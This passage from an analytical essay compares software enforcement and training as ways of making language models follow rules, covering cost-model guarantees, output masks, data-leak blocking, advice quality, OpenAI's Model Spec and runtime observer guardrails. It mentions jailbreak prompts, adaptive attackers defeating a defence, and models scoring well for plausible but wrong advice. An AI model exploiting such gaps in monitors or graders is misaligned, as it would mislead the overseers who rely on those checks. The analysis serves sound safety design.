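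The guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. The paper states that the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", so individual answers can still be harmful. The guarantee also applies to the best possible solution, which real training may not find. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment instead of calculating it from *R*max, and they added a KL penalty that the theorem does not include.

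Above all, the guarantee concerns the cost model's scores. A language model fine-tuned on 2,500 labelled examples produces those scores, and it makes mistakes. Of the 898 responses from the new system that it rated safe, human experts judged 56 unsafe. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the cost model counted 14 unsafe answers from the system, compared with 98 from the earlier method the system was meant to improve on. This is a large improvement, but an attacker could reuse the prompts that worked.

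Pandit and colleagues also describe a version that acts on each response. It samples several candidates and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty, weighted by λ, for harm above a set limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This bound holds for every response, but it still depends on how well the cost model detects harm.

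### Three rules under both methods

To enforce "reply in valid JSON", the developer who will use the output writes a schema, and software turns it into a mask. The mask blocks any token that would put valid JSON out of reach. This is the closest safety property to the rule, which is not itself a safety property because an unfinished object is invalid but can still become valid. A response that hits its length limit halfway through an object can therefore satisfy the mask and still break the rule. A mask could prevent this by reserving enough tokens to close every open bracket. Wrong values would still get through, as would outputs that the tool's grammar allows but the schema forbids.

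To train a model to follow the same rule, someone must collect examples with correct answers or write a program that grades the model's answers. Training can also improve the values, but *STAGE* showed that some outputs will still break the schema.

"Never e-mail company files to outsiders" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of sending and software can block it. The company's administrators have to define which files belong to the company, who counts as an outsider, and which actions send something. Schneider warned that some ways of sending may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent might also leak a file through a calendar invitation or a shared link. The software would miss unlabelled files and files sent to a colleague who forwards them outside. It would block a contract that a manager wants to send to an outside lawyer, unless someone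 had written an exception.

A developer could train a model to learn that lawyers may receive contracts. The training would need examples of proper and improper requests, including some planted by strangers. But an adaptive attacker sometimes succeeded even against SecOPD, and a single leaked file can do lasting damage. It makes more sense to have software enforce this rule and let a person approve exceptions.

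The rule "Do not give advice that leaves the user worse off" is hard to enforce exactly, for several reasons. Whether a user is worse off depends on how they would have fared without the advice, which a monitor cannot observe. The verdict can also change over time, as when a bad investment recovers. Judging the result after one year would give a final verdict, but too late to stop the model from giving the advice.

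Developers can exactly enforce a substitute for good medical advice, such as a list of approved answers. Doctors could write the list and software could block everything else, an approach that Glukhov and colleagues mention for the strictest cases. The model would then be useless for any question the doctors had not foreseen, and an approved answer could still be wrong for a particular patient. Developers can instead train the model by writing principles and having people or other models compare answers. These comparisons can reflect only how good the advice looks when the model gives it, so a high score may go to advice that is plausible but wrong, or that suits most people but harms someone with an unusual condition.

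### Judgement or narrower rules

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to rely more on the models' judgement. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

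The advice rule shows the appeal of learning from examples. If someone asks for a plan to fast for ten days, a good adviser would first ask about diabetes and medication. Nobody could list every such question in advance, but a model that has learned what care involves might generate the right one.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec limits what is left to the model's judgement. It keeps firm boundaries and human oversight, and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, justifies such limits by arguing that OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone if models used its view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey. But writing down a value does not guarantee that a model will act on it, and no program can check whether an answer showed care, so developers have to rely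 on sampled conversations and on judges who may disagree.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues for firmer control while a system is running. It describes a trade-off between how many situations a control covers and how strong it is. A classifier that only detects harm does not prevent it; prevention requires something like a robot's shield, which would have to rule out any reply that could lead to an unacceptable state, whatever the user said next.

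In their own system, one model proposes a reply and an observer checks it against separate rules before the user sees it. If the reply breaks a rule by more than a set tolerance, the observer has the model try again or uses a prepared response. Designers can change a rule without retraining the model. In one application, models told to make small talk gradually drifted into offering facts and help, and the observer kept the conversation casual by checking qualities such as length and tone.

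Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the system gives no absolute guarantee. One of their rules requires an empathy score of at least 0.5 whenever a user's frustration passes a threshold. If the frustration score is 0.82, above the threshold, the observer rejects a reply that scores 0.21 for empathy. The comparison is exact, but both scores are estimates. If the software scores a user's angry sarcasm as good humour, the rule does not apply.
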